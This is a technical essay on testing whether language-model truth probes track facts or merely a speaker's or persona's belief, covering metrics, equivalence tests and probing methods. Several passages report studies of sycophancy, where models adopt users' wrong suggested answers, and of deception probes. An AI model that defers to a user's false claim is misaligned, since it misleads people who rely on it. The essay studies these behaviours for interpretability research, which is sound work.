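The verb matters too. "Ben knows that bats are blind" implies that bats are blind, so "knows" is unsuitable here. Even "believes" can cause problems, because models are bad at separating a reported belief from the facts. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower when X was false, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

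The models often answered whether X is true instead of the question they were asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43 percent of the chains mainly checked the facts. On false claims, those chains led to the right answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest. Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, averaged over four phrases such as "I think" and "I am certain". So the models can mostly do the task when the instructions make it clear.

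That could spoil the speaker test. If a model checks the facts instead of tracking what Ben believes, a feature that normally follows the speaker may give the factual answer for both Ana and Ben, and so pass. Nguyen and Salim studied first-person beliefs and mainly examined the models' answers, so reports about a third person might cause less confusion. It would still be sensible to ask the model separately what Ben believes and drop any prompt where it answers incorrectly.

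A persona prompt is an instruction, and an instruction can move a truth reading without supplying any evidence. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3, using basic yes-or-no questions with nothing else in the prompt. They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, wrong answers to new science questions scored as more factual than right ones. The direction may have tracked which answer the situation required, which usually happens to be the true one. "Stay in character" requires particular answers too. Persona prompts also change the format, so true and false claims need scoring under the same prompt, as in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

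A described user is both a source of information about bats and the audience for the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, separated these roles. They had a user suggest a wrong answer to a factual question, then told the model that either the user or only a private grader would see its reply. The wrong suggestion shifted the answers of four frontier models by similar amounts in both cases. The models understood who would receive the reply, because they could use this information in a side task where the number of points depended on it.

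This suggests that a described user influences factual answers mostly through what the user claims. It also lets the researcher vary the audience alone. "Ben will read your answer" contains no information about bats, so a feature that changes when this sentence is added probably doesn't represent truth. But if audiences hardly affect the model, such a small change will reveal few of the features that are mistaken for truth.

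The little work there is on internal readings points the same way. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe on the first turn of a conversation, freezes it and applies it again after the user's next message. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with whichever answer the model ended up with. If this holds more widely, whether a user moves the reading depends on whether they persuade the model to change its answer. The researcher should therefore record the model's answer under each speaker as well as the feature's value.

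*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a useful way to build prompts with described users. It gives the model a science or maths question along with a user's biography and preferred answer. For example, the user might have a mathematics PhD and believe the answer is (A). It then pairs cases that share the question and biography but differ in the user's preferred answer and in whether the model changed its own answer. Keeping the biography fixed stops the model's general reaction to mathematicians from affecting the comparison, but it doesn't control for the PhD being a good reason to think the answer is (A).

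A separate problem arises when the speaker is unlikely to make the claim. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) recounts an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which a statement supporting Taiwan's independence got 85 percent agreement from a model with no source and 0 percent when they attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government. This may not describe what happened inside the model, but it is consistent with the model having rated the statement lower because the speaker was unlikely to make it. "A zoologist says that bats are blind" also pairs a speaker with an unlikely claim.

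Researchers who change the speaker can also change the channel by accident. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot with 20 cases per model, AI agents received the same false finding either as tool output or as prose attributed to a person. One model revised its conclusion in 7.7 percent of eligible cases after the tool output and in 76.9 percent after the prose. The paper notes that the source and the channel changed together, so the data cannot show which mattered. By contrast, Shapira and colleagues found tool results among the most persuasive sources in their experiments. There seems to be no fixed ranking that researchers could correct for, so every speaker's claim should arrive through the same channel.

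### A speaker's word is evidence

Testimony is the main confound. The truth feature tracks whether a claim is true given the information available to the model, and a reliable speaker's assertion adds to that information. A truth feature that changes after such an assertion is therefore working properly, but the speaker test would reject it.

Suppose that Ben asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the model starts out giving the claim probability $\pi$, Bayes' rule says that after his assertion it should give

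$$P(c \mid \text{Ben asserts } c) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1 - \pi)}.$$

With a prior of 0.5 this is $0.45 / 0.55$, or about 0.82, and with a prior of 0.99 it is about 0.998. Suppose also that Ben denies every claim he doesn't assert, so he denies true claims with probability 0.1 and false ones with probability 0.8.

| Prior | After Ben asserts it | After Ben denies it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
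| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.818 | 0.111 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.07 |

Settled claims, which the model is already sure about, give the clearest test. A feature that tracks Ben's belief should go from about 1 to about 0 in every row. On a settled claim, the truth feature moves by less than a tenth of that, so the two are easy to tell apart. On an open claim, the truth feature moves by 0.71, and with a little noise a researcher could easily mistake it for a feature that follows the speaker.

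The advantage depends on the scale, however. Under Bayes' rule, a given statement shifts the log odds, $\ln[\pi / (1 - \pi)]$, by the same amount whatever the prior. Here an assertion adds 1.5 and a denial subtracts 2.1. The weighted sum inside a linear probe, before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1, may behave like log odds. If so, it would swing by 3.6 between assertion and denial on settled and open claims alike. The sign would still separate the features. A true claim with a prior of 0.99 has log odds of 4.6, which Ben's denial lowers only to 2.5, while a speaker-following feature should drop below zero.

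Language models treat assertions as evidence, though they don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of a wrong option. They attributed this support to different sources, such as the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. Sources that sounded more credible changed more answers. The user's unsupported opinion had less influence than a credible source but somewhat more than an unnamed acquaintance's. The models also followed a source more often when the researchers described it as more accurate, with stated accuracies of 20, 50 and 90 percent.

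The models answered these questions correctly without the assertions, so on the Bayesian picture one might expect them to keep their answers. Either they gave the wrong options more weight than their correct answers suggested, or they overreacted to the assertions. The first explanation is credible because another model had found the wrong options plausible. Before calling a claim settled, the researcher should therefore check both that the model answers correctly and that it gives the claim a probability near 0 or 1 across several wordings.

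Models differ widely in how often they adopt suggested answers. In a comparison that included both helpful and misleading suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78 percent of the time and a credible source's answer 98 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 percent, respectively. A researcher could get a cleaner result by choosing a model that rarely adopts suggested answers, but the result might not hold for a model that adopts them more often.

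Shapira and colleagues reduced deference to users in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by setting to zero 1,000 weights chosen only for their part in that deference. The models also took less notice of experts, reference works and tools, even when those were right. The effect of testimony therefore seems to be part of how these models use information in a prompt, so removing it by making a model less sycophantic would change the thing under study.

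Even an anonymous remark has a lot of influence on a model's probability estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models for the probability of a statement before and after they received new information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The new information was presented either as "something else you learned" or as something that "someone said". Attributing it to "someone" reduced the average change in probability in 13 of 15 model set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. In the three main set-ups, the average change was about 19 to 25 points when the information was presented as fact, and hearsay produced between three-quarters and nine-tenths of that change.

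The discount was also uneven. For OLMo-2, a small open model, hearsay cut the effect of supporting information from 14.4 points to 4.7 but left the effect of undermining information almost unchanged. For gpt-6.1-sol, hearsay weakened the effect of undermining information more. Hearsay also made more probabilities move in the wrong direction in all three main set-ups. Jhang measured the probabilities that models reported, which may differ from their internal readings, but the pattern suggests that estimating the effect of testimony once and subtracting it from every result probably won't work.

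A better approach is to choose speakers whose words carry little evidence. If Ben chairs a flat-earth society, he will say that the Earth is flat whether or not it is. The probability of his saying so is close to 1 in either case, so by Bayes' rule the posterior stays close to the prior. A party spokesman repeating a well-known party line also provides little evidence, and this works for open questions as well as settled ones. For a true-or-false claim, one could also describe the speaker as right exactly half the time. These approaches assume that the model correctly discounts what predictable and unreliable speakers say. Shapira and colleagues' accuracy experiment shows that models take reliability into account, but not that they adjust for it by the right amount.

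### Text that should make no difference

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studies how truth probes respond to earlier sentences in a prompt. It distinguishes three things a probe might measure. A prior belief doesn't depend on the context. A conditional belief assumes the context is true. A marginal belief depends on whether the model itself believes the context, so it should be the same whether the prompt affirms or denies a premise.

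If a probe measures conditional belief, it will treat Ben's assertion that bats are blind as a fact and return a high value for that claim, then a lower value if he denies it. The probe would then behave exactly like a speaker-following feature, even though it doesn't represent what Ben believes.

In one experiment, each prompt contained a school science question, a premise labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed answer, in that order. For example, a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight could be followed by the premise that December falls in New York's winter. The researchers trained some probes without any premises, which ought to make them favour prior belief. One of these probes, on Llama2-7b, gave an average score of 0.78 to answers that followed from the premises when the premises were labelled correct, and 0.59 when they were labelled incorrect. For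 answers that contradicted the premises, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. The researchers found no layer in that model where a probe both beat chance and was unaffected by the premises.

For the same probe, an unrelated premise moved the reading about 90 percent as far as a relevant one, and a premise made of random characters moved it slightly further than the relevant one did. Training the probe on prompts that already contained premises lowered both figures to a little over half. These were older models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and newer models may shift less. Still, a shift after "Ben says that bats are blind" could occur simply because the prompt contains another sentence. To measure this effect, a filler condition could have Ben say that his bus is late before the usual test sentence about bats.

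The choice of layer also matters. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared the direction that encodes truth with and without added context in four models. The two directions were almost at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. A probe trained on bare claims may therefore fail in early layers when any speaker is added, regardless of whose belief it tracks.

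### Which claims to use

The best test claims are ones that the model reliably answers correctly but many real people get wrong. Common myths fit well, as do well-established facts that many people find hard to believe. Because the model's answer is already reliable, a speaker's testimony can do little to change it.

Using only settled claims tests a truth feature least well on hard claims, where it would be most useful. The researcher has to assume that a feature that stays fixed on settled claims will also stay fixed on hard ones.

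There is some evidence against that assumption. After their opposite-day experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a more robust factuality direction and replayed whole conversations to Gemma 3, including one about whether an AI system is conscious. Along this direction, basic science questions kept roughly their original readings throughout. Questions on the topic of the conversation flipped, and answers that scored as factual at the start scored as non-factual by the end. With only the science questions, the direction would have looked stable. These conversations put much more pressure on the model than one remark from Ben would, and a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect. Still, the difference between the two sets of questions seems large enough to justify including some harder claims, voiced by speakers whose views are predictable, and reporting them separately.

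Some claims don't belong in the test at all:

- Claims whose truth depends on who is speaking. "I am hungry" can be true for Ana and false for Ben, so a truth feature *ought* to move. Some cases are less obvious. Lampinen and colleagues' general questions include "Are you a large language model?", which has no clear answer once the model is playing Ben. Words like "here", "now" and "our president" cause the same trouble.
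- Value judgements. If people disagree about whether Taiwan should be independent because they want different things, there may be no fact for the reading to stay fixed on. Claims about what a treaty says or how a vote went are fine.
- Claims that are true only inside a fiction. Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in the stories, but no such man lived in London. If the model plays Dr Watson, the setting changes along with the speaker.
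- Claims that the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, made up statements about places that don't exist, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Probes with only two possible outcomes often labelled statements like these true or false with confidence. A steady reading on such a claim is no sign that the feature tracks truth.

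Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that a value of 0.5 is ambiguous, since it can reflect uncertainty in either the model or the probe. Their probe has a third outcome, "neither", and a researcher could use a similar probe to screen claims before the test.

### A short checklist

Prompts are cheap. With 50 claims and four speakers who each assert and deny every claim, the main test takes 400 of them.

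- Cross every claim with every speaker, and have each speaker take both sides. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a paper on sycophancy, uses a similar grid in which the user's opinion is either present or neutralised and the supplied answer either agrees with it or opposes it. Mark the pairings that sound implausible, so that their effect is visible.
- Include contested claims in both directions, with as many truths that a speaker rejects as falsehoods that the speaker accepts.
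- Add a condition with no speaker. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' probabilities when nobody holds the belief, when a third party does and when the user does, which separates the effect of any believer from the extra effect of the user. The filler remark about the bus belongs here too.
- Fit each candidate once and then leave it alone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction in every condition before concluding that a representation has changed. A probe refitted for each speaker could give a different reading because the probe changed, even if the model's activations did not.

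## Measuring how much a feature moves

Crossing every claim with every speaker gives a grid of readings for each candidate, with a row for each claim and a column for each speaker. A truth feature should differ a lot between rows and hardly at all within one. The speaker share puts a number on this. It is the part of a feature's variance that comes from changing the speaker while the claim stays the same:

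$$\text{speaker share} = \frac{W}{W + B}$$

$W$ is the variance of the readings within a row, averaged over all the rows, and $B$ is the variance of the row averages. If the researcher calculates each variance by dividing by the number of values rather than by one fewer, $W + B$ equals the variance of the whole grid. The share ranges from 0, for a feature that never moves with the speaker, to 1, for a feature that has the same average on every claim, so that all its variation within the grid comes from changing the speaker.

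If each claim is treated as a cluster, the speaker share is one minus the intraclass correlation, a measure statisticians have long used. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* defines the intraclass correlation as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance.

### Why only contested claims should count

Suppose a feature tracks exactly what the speaker believes. Ana and Ben both believe half of the claims they agree on and both reject the other half. The feature reads 0.95 on the claims they both believe and 0.05 on those they both reject. On contested claims it reads 0.9 for the speaker who believes the claim and 0.1 for the other. These two readings are each 0.4 from their average, so the variance across speakers is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. On an agreed claim the variance is zero because the reading is the same for both speakers.

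| Contested claims in the test | $W$ | $B$ | Speaker share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.160 | 0 | 100% |
| Half | 0.080 | 0.101 | 44% |
| One in ten | 0.016 | 0.182 | 8% |

The feature is the same in every row of the table and follows the speaker perfectly; only the mix of claims changes. A second feature tracks truth, averaging 0.9 on true claims and 0.1 on false ones, but its value is 0.1 higher than average for Ana and 0.1 lower for Ben. Its share is 6 percent whatever the mix. When one claim in ten is contested, the two features have similar shares, but on contested claims alone the share is 100 percent for the first feature and 6 percent for the second.

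The intraclass correlation has the same weakness. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that researchers can raise it by choosing participants who differ more in age, even though the scanner's measurements don't improve. Adding easy, uncontested claims to a speaker test can likewise raise the correlation without making the feature more stable. The score should therefore be calculated only from contested claims, and the uncontested ones reported separately as a check that the feature still works.

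*Persona Perspectives* shows that a pooled score could hide a large shift on controversial statements. Its three truth probes for Llama 3.1 8B were 94 to 99 percent accurate on ordinary statements with no persona. Accuracy stayed high under both political personas, except that one probe fell from 97 to 88 percent when the model played a conservative. On controversial statements that liberals tend to endorse, the ordinary linear probe gave a median probability of 86 percent with no persona, 98 percent when the model played a liberal, and well below 50 percent when it played a conservative. If the 1,840 ordinary test statements were pooled with the 360 controversial ones, only about one in six would be controversial.

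Reporting the share before and after subtracting each speaker's average over all claims helps show what kind of movement makes up $W$. In the truth feature above, all of $W$ comes from a constant gap between Ana and Ben, so the subtraction brings the share to zero. The belief feature's share does not change, provided that Ana and Ben believe equally many of the claims, because the feature's average is then 0.5 for both of them. The researcher should also state the scale, because the share depends on it. On log odds, the belief feature's share is 36 percent instead of 44.

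A second measure, the flip rate, is easier to interpret. It is the fraction of contested claims on which the reading crosses 0.5 when the speaker changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a similar measure for paraphrases, the fraction of questions on which a model gives at least two different answers across rewordings. If applied to speakers, that fraction can rise but not fall as a researcher adds more of them, so it is fairer to compute the flip rate for each pair of speakers and average the results. The paper also counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. In a speaker test, the useful distinction is between flips towards what the speaker believes and flips away from it, since noise should produce both about equally often.

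The flip rate misses a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 but counts a trivial one from 0.51 to 0.49. The speaker share avoids both problems, so it makes sense to report it alongside the flip rate.

### A noise floor from harmless rewording

A feature's reading can change even when the speaker stays the same. For example, "Ben says that bats are blind" and "According to Ben, bats are blind" will give slightly different readings. The share of variation attributed to the speaker is hard to interpret without knowing how large these wording effects are.

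Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured the effect of wording in Qwen2-7B. They took the right and wrong answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions and put each answer in five forms, such as "To be precise, ..." and "Simply put, ...". Within the few dimensions that best separated right answers from wrong ones, the variance was 243 between wordings of the same answer and 4,224 between answers. Wording therefore accounted for 5.4 percent of the total, computed the same way as the speaker share. The belief feature that scored 8 percent on the diluted test would have been barely above that baseline. These rewordings were mild, and changing sentence structure may move a feature more.

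Some features move so much when questions are reworded that a speaker test would be pointless. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found an "honesty direction" with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the questions used to find it, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased held-out questions. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. If rewording changes the scores that much, a shift between Ana and Ben would not be evidence about belief.

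Testing each speaker with only one wording can also lead to the wrong ranking of speakers. *Talked Out of the Truth*, a 2026 paper on sycophancy in models that handle both images and text, compared five ways of pressing a model towards a wrong answer, with several wordings of each. Plainly stating the wrong answer swayed the models most on average, 60 percent of the time, ranging from 47 to 68 percent depending on the wording. With the least effective wording, it swayed them slightly less often than an appeal to authority did. Overall, the standard deviation between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times that between wordings of the same kind.

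To set the floor, the researcher can hold one speaker fixed, use as many paraphrases as there are speakers in the main test, apply the same formula, and subtract the result from $W$. The number of paraphrases should match the number of speakers because a variance computed from two readings tends to be smaller than one computed from five. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a similar correction when it measures how much paraphrasing changes a model's moral verdicts. It subtracts the variance that sampling alone would produce and replaces any negative result with zero. In a speaker test, it is better to average over claims before replacing negative results with zero, because doing so for each claim removes only downward noise and biases the average upward.

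### Failing to find movement

If the readings for Ana and Ben don't differ significantly, the feature may be stable, or the test may have had too few claims to detect a difference. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the standard remedy, an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference in either direction would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large. With the usual 5 percent error rate, the feature passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside those bounds.

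*Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of studies of mock jurors, shows what an equivalence test adds. In two experiments, the authority of a source had no significant effect. With bounds of 0.2 standard deviations either way, the test established equivalence in the first experiment ($p = 0.003$) but narrowly failed to in the second ($p = 0.051$), leaving open whether authority had an effect outside those bounds.

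A speaker test can measure the swing on each contested claim, meaning the reading for a speaker who believes the claim minus the reading for one who rejects it. The test also needs bounds within which a swing is too small to matter. Tomek and colleagues give an example in which acidity could explain a drug's effect on muscle only if pH changed by about 0.3, and they suggest bounds of 0.1, a third of that change. The belief feature above swings by 0.8, so the same ratio gives bounds of about ±0.27. For comparison, testimony alone can move a truth feature by 0.07 on a settled claim. Bounds of ±0.2 lie between these two figures and seem reasonable.

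The choice of bounds largely determines how many claims the test needs. If swings vary between claims with a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula in Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, shows that an 80 percent chance of success requires about 20 claims for bounds of ±0.2 and nearly 80 for ±0.1. Both figures assume that the true average swing is zero. If testimony moves the feature by 0.07 on average, showing that the average is below 0.1 would take more than 600 claims, so very tight bounds would mostly penalise features for responding properly to evidence.

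An average swing near zero doesn't show that the feature stays fixed, since swings of +0.8 on half the claims and −0.8 on the rest would cancel out. The speaker share detects such swings. It cannot be negative, so its test needs only an upper bound, a variant that Lakens also covers. Both tests use the claim as the unit of evidence, because ten wordings of the bat claim are not ten independent observations. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole claims.

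### Features that are stable and useless

Irrelevant features can pass the speaker test too, as noted earlier. A feature that tracks sentence length has a speaker share of zero. For a constant, both $W$ and $B$ are zero and the share is undefined. Invariance is therefore useful only together with other requirements:

| Feature | Fixed across speakers | Opposite for a negation | Varies between claims | Fits trusted labels |
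|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | Yes | Yes, trivially | No | No |
| Sentence length | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Contains "not" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Speaker's belief | No | Yes | Yes | For some speakers |
| Popular opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not on known myths |
| Truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The word "not" fails in the third column because that column compares affirmative claims, none of which contains the word. The constant passes the negation requirement because that requirement has no equivalent of the confidence term, which rules out this trivial solution in CCS.

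The number of trusted labels the test needs depends on what they are used for. When Cho and colleagues fitted a classifier from scratch on Qwen2-7B, its AUROC was 0.64 with 10 labels, 0.78 with 25 and 0.87 with 100. Choosing among a handful of finished candidates should need fewer labels, because they are only used to rule out the wrong candidates.

### Training a feature not to move

A researcher can search for a direction that meets all four requirements at once, instead of testing existing candidates. EleutherAI did this in its work on paraphrase invariance, using the VINC-S method (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision).

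The method starts from clusters. Each cluster contains several paraphrases of one claim, and each paraphrase comes with its negation. The researcher records the activations for all of them and averages within each cluster, once for the claim and once for the negation. A direction $w$ gives each activation $x$ the score $w^\top x$, and four terms say what a good direction should do:

- The variance term is large when the cluster averages spread out along $w$, so that different claims get different scores.
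- The invariance term subtracts the average variance within clusters, which penalises any difference between paraphrases.
- The consistency term is large when a claim's score and its negation's score are negatively correlated.
- The supervision term is large when $w$ separates the average of the claims labelled true from the average of those labelled false. Used alone, it gives the simple "difference in means" probe.

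Each term has the form $w^\top A_j w$ for some symmetric matrix $A_j$ built from covariances. Adding them with chosen weights gives one matrix $A$, and the task is to maximise $w^\top A w$ over directions of length one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$A w = \lambda w,$$

which means that $w$ is an eigenvector of $A$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The value of the objective there is $\lambda$, so the answer is the eigenvector with the largest $\lambda$. This gives the best direction in one calculation, whereas CCS can return different probes on different runs. As with CCS, labels settle the sign of $w$.

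EleutherAI also uses *LEACE* (2023), a concept-erasure method, to remove information about which paraphrase template an activation came from. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the erased label better with the activations than without them. When the label is known for every item, the paper's "oracle" version subtracts whatever a linear regression on the label predicts. For template labels, this means subtracting each template's average activation and adding back the overall average. CCS does much the same when it normalises the "Yes" and "No" texts separately.

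The gains on the "Alice" and "Bob" models were small. The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference in means, on test questions that were harder than the training ones. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". The variance term mattered more, and the consistency term worsened the all-layer average. One reason for caution is that the training activations came from a position in the text that the models' fine-tuning had not covered.

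*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested a related idea. It trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and added a penalty for giving different answers to a question and the strong model's rephrasing of it. The penalty also brought no improvement on the datasets tested, though the researchers hadn't tuned the method much. Canavan and colleagues later found no technique that performed reliably on all three of their challenges, even when they combined label-free methods with training on easy labelled questions.

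### Speakers in place of paraphrases

VINC-S could be turned into a speaker test with little change. Each cluster would contain one claim made by several speakers instead of one claim worded several ways, and the invariance term would then penalise a feature for moving when the speaker changes. Nobody appears to have tried this, so what follows is a prediction from the mathematics.

The variance and invariance terms would use the same quantities as the speaker share. For a direction with total variance $V$ and speaker share $r$, and with both weights set to one, they add up to

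$$V(1 - r) - Vr = V(1 - 2r).$$

A direction with $V = 1$ and a share of 20 percent scores 0.6, higher than a perfectly stable direction with $V = 0.5$. So the method can rank a prominent feature that moves somewhat above a faint one that doesn't move at all. Raising the weight on invariance above 1.5 would reverse this ranking, but no single weight is right for every model.

Including agreed claims would also dilute the penalty. If all the claims are contested, the belief feature from the worked example scores −0.16, and a truth feature with equally confident readings scores +0.16. If only one in ten is contested, the scores are +0.166 and +0.198, close enough that a small difference in another term could reverse their order.

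Erasing the speaker's identity subtracts each speaker's average activation. This would not work as a substitute, because it removes a constant gap between Ana and Ben but leaves a belief feature unchanged if its average is the same for both. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing an attribute over the whole dataset from erasing it within each class of the task. In the earlier table of four claims, for example, the speaker's belief averages 0.5 for both Ana and Ben overall, but among the true claims it averages 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so a classifier could still get information about the speaker from it.

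EleutherAI's method for scoring the finished probe would also need to change. It averages each claim's score over all the paraphrases. If the researcher averaged over speakers as well, a feature that follows the speaker would look stable, because the score would reflect only the panel's average opinion. The researcher has to keep each speaker's scores separate.

Some work on personas relies on directions that vary between characters, many of which a search for truth would penalise. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* finds the three directions along which a set of honest and deceptive characters differ most and trains its deception probes only on those. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. This makes sense because deception depends on the character the model is playing.

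### Why the test needs speakers the training never saw

If a feature was trained to stay fixed for Ana and Ben, its stability for them is no evidence that it is stable in general. Requiring perfect stability across 50 claims and four speakers imposes 150 linear equations on $w$, three for each claim. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each layer, so at least 3,946 independent directions satisfy every equation. Many of them could still move for a fifth speaker or a fifty-first claim.

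In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks Gemma 3 would choose while playing a given persona, then applied each probe while the model played a different one. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the persona used in training, but only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. These figures don't apply directly to truth probes, because a preference probe, unlike a truth probe, should follow the current persona. But they suggest that either kind of probe may be biased towards the persona it was trained on.

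With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, training probes on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation for a held-out persona from 0.49 to 0.71. But the probes did much worse on a persona created by fine-tuning rather than by a prompt. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to be a sadist, probes transferred between it and the ordinary assistant with correlations of only −0.10 and 0.05. Held-out speakers should therefore include some of a kind not used to train the probe, such as members of a different political party or a persona fine-tuned into the model.

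The claims also need to be split between training and test data. Cho and colleagues kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. A probe trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.998 on its own training data and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. Only the second figure measures how well the probe generalises.

Choosing a candidate feature counts as training too. If a researcher computes the speaker share of a thousand features and keeps the one with the lowest, some of that feature's measured stability will be due to chance. The researcher should then freeze the feature, set the equivalence bounds, and measure it once more on new speakers and new contested claims.

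## Trying the test on features known to follow a speaker's belief

It makes sense to try the speaker test on features whose behaviour is already known before using it on unfamiliar ones. The test should reject a feature that follows a speaker's belief and keep one that tracks the facts. Several published experiments provide features of both kinds. They report accuracies rather than speaker shares or flip rates, but the accuracies sometimes limit the possible flip rate.

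### Alice and the film reviews

Any yes-or-no property of a question can get a perfect score from CCS. The proof in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* takes a few lines. Let $h$ be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, in any pattern, and build a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss on each question is

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0,$$

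because the first bracket cancels and either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always zero. The property could be "the answer is yes", but "Alice thinks the answer is yes" works equally well.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose we take any probe and replace both outputs $p$ with $1 - p$ on some of the questions. The sum of the two outputs stays the same distance from one, so the consistency term doesn't change. The confidence term doesn't change either, provided that it treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0. The original loss doesn't do this, but the paper's corrected version does. By choosing which questions to flip, we can give the probe any pattern of answers without changing the loss.

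With 50 claims and four speakers, a speaker requirement cuts the number of possible patterns from $2^{200}$ to $2^{50}$, which is still many. But the theorems only show that probes producing these patterns exist. A linear probe may be unable to produce most of the patterns, and training may never find them.

To see what training does find, the researchers used film reviews and asked whether each one was positive or negative. They added a line to each prompt, chosen at random, saying either that Alice thinks the review is positive or that she thinks it is negative. They tested three old models, Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions). For each method they trained 50 probes from different random starting points.

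The label-free probes on Chinchilla classified the reviews well when the prompts left out Alice, but when her opinion was included, they predicted it accurately and did badly on the reviews. This happened with CCS and with two simpler methods, one of which finds the direction of greatest variation. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while for T5-FLAN-XXL the researchers repeated it five times. Probes trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations also contained the right answer. The label-free methods picked up Alice's opinion because it was more prominent.

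The Alice probes should fail the speaker test, and the labelled ones should pass. Nobody seems to have run the test on these probes, and each review appeared with only one of the two opinions. Because the opinions were random, though, a probe's rate of agreement with Alice, $a$, gives a lower bound on how often it would flip. A review adds 1 to the expected agreement count if the probe's reading switches with her opinion, ½ if the reading never changes, and 0 if it switches the wrong way. The fraction of reviews on which the reading switches with her opinion is therefore at least $2a - 1$. A probe that agrees with Alice 95 percent of the time must flip on at least 90 percent of reviews. By similar reasoning, a probe that classifies 95 percent of the reviews correctly can flip on at most 10 percent.

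The prompt would need some editing first. It introduces Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies, so her opinion is evidence about the review, and popular opinion in the prompt's scenario changes whenever hers does. A cleaner version would leave out the two sentences that describe her this way.

These probes also may not represent Alice's belief at all. According to a footnote in the paper, they may only detect whether the "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. A word-matching feature would also fail the speaker test, because the match changes with her opinion. The test is therefore useful for removing bad candidates, but failing it doesn't show that a feature represents anybody's belief.

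Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how word matching could survive CCS's normalisation. Alice's opinion is the same in both texts of a contrast pair, so by itself it shouldn't affect the difference between them. But a feature for "these two words match" does differ within the pair, in a direction that depends on her opinion. To address this, they sort the pairs into clusters of similar activations and normalise each cluster separately. They tested the method on another distraction from the earlier paper, in which each prompt ends with a random word such as "banana" or "shed". On Mistral-7B, average CCS accuracy rose from 53 to 77 percent, compared with 94 percent for a probe trained on labels. They say the method doesn't address the difference between what a model knows and what it simulates someone knowing.

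A subtler experiment gave Alice a consistent character instead of a random opinion. The task was to pick the topic of a short text from two choices. In the example answers, Alice is right about every topic except companies, where she deliberately answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies, and on those almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. The probes did fairly well on the other texts. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

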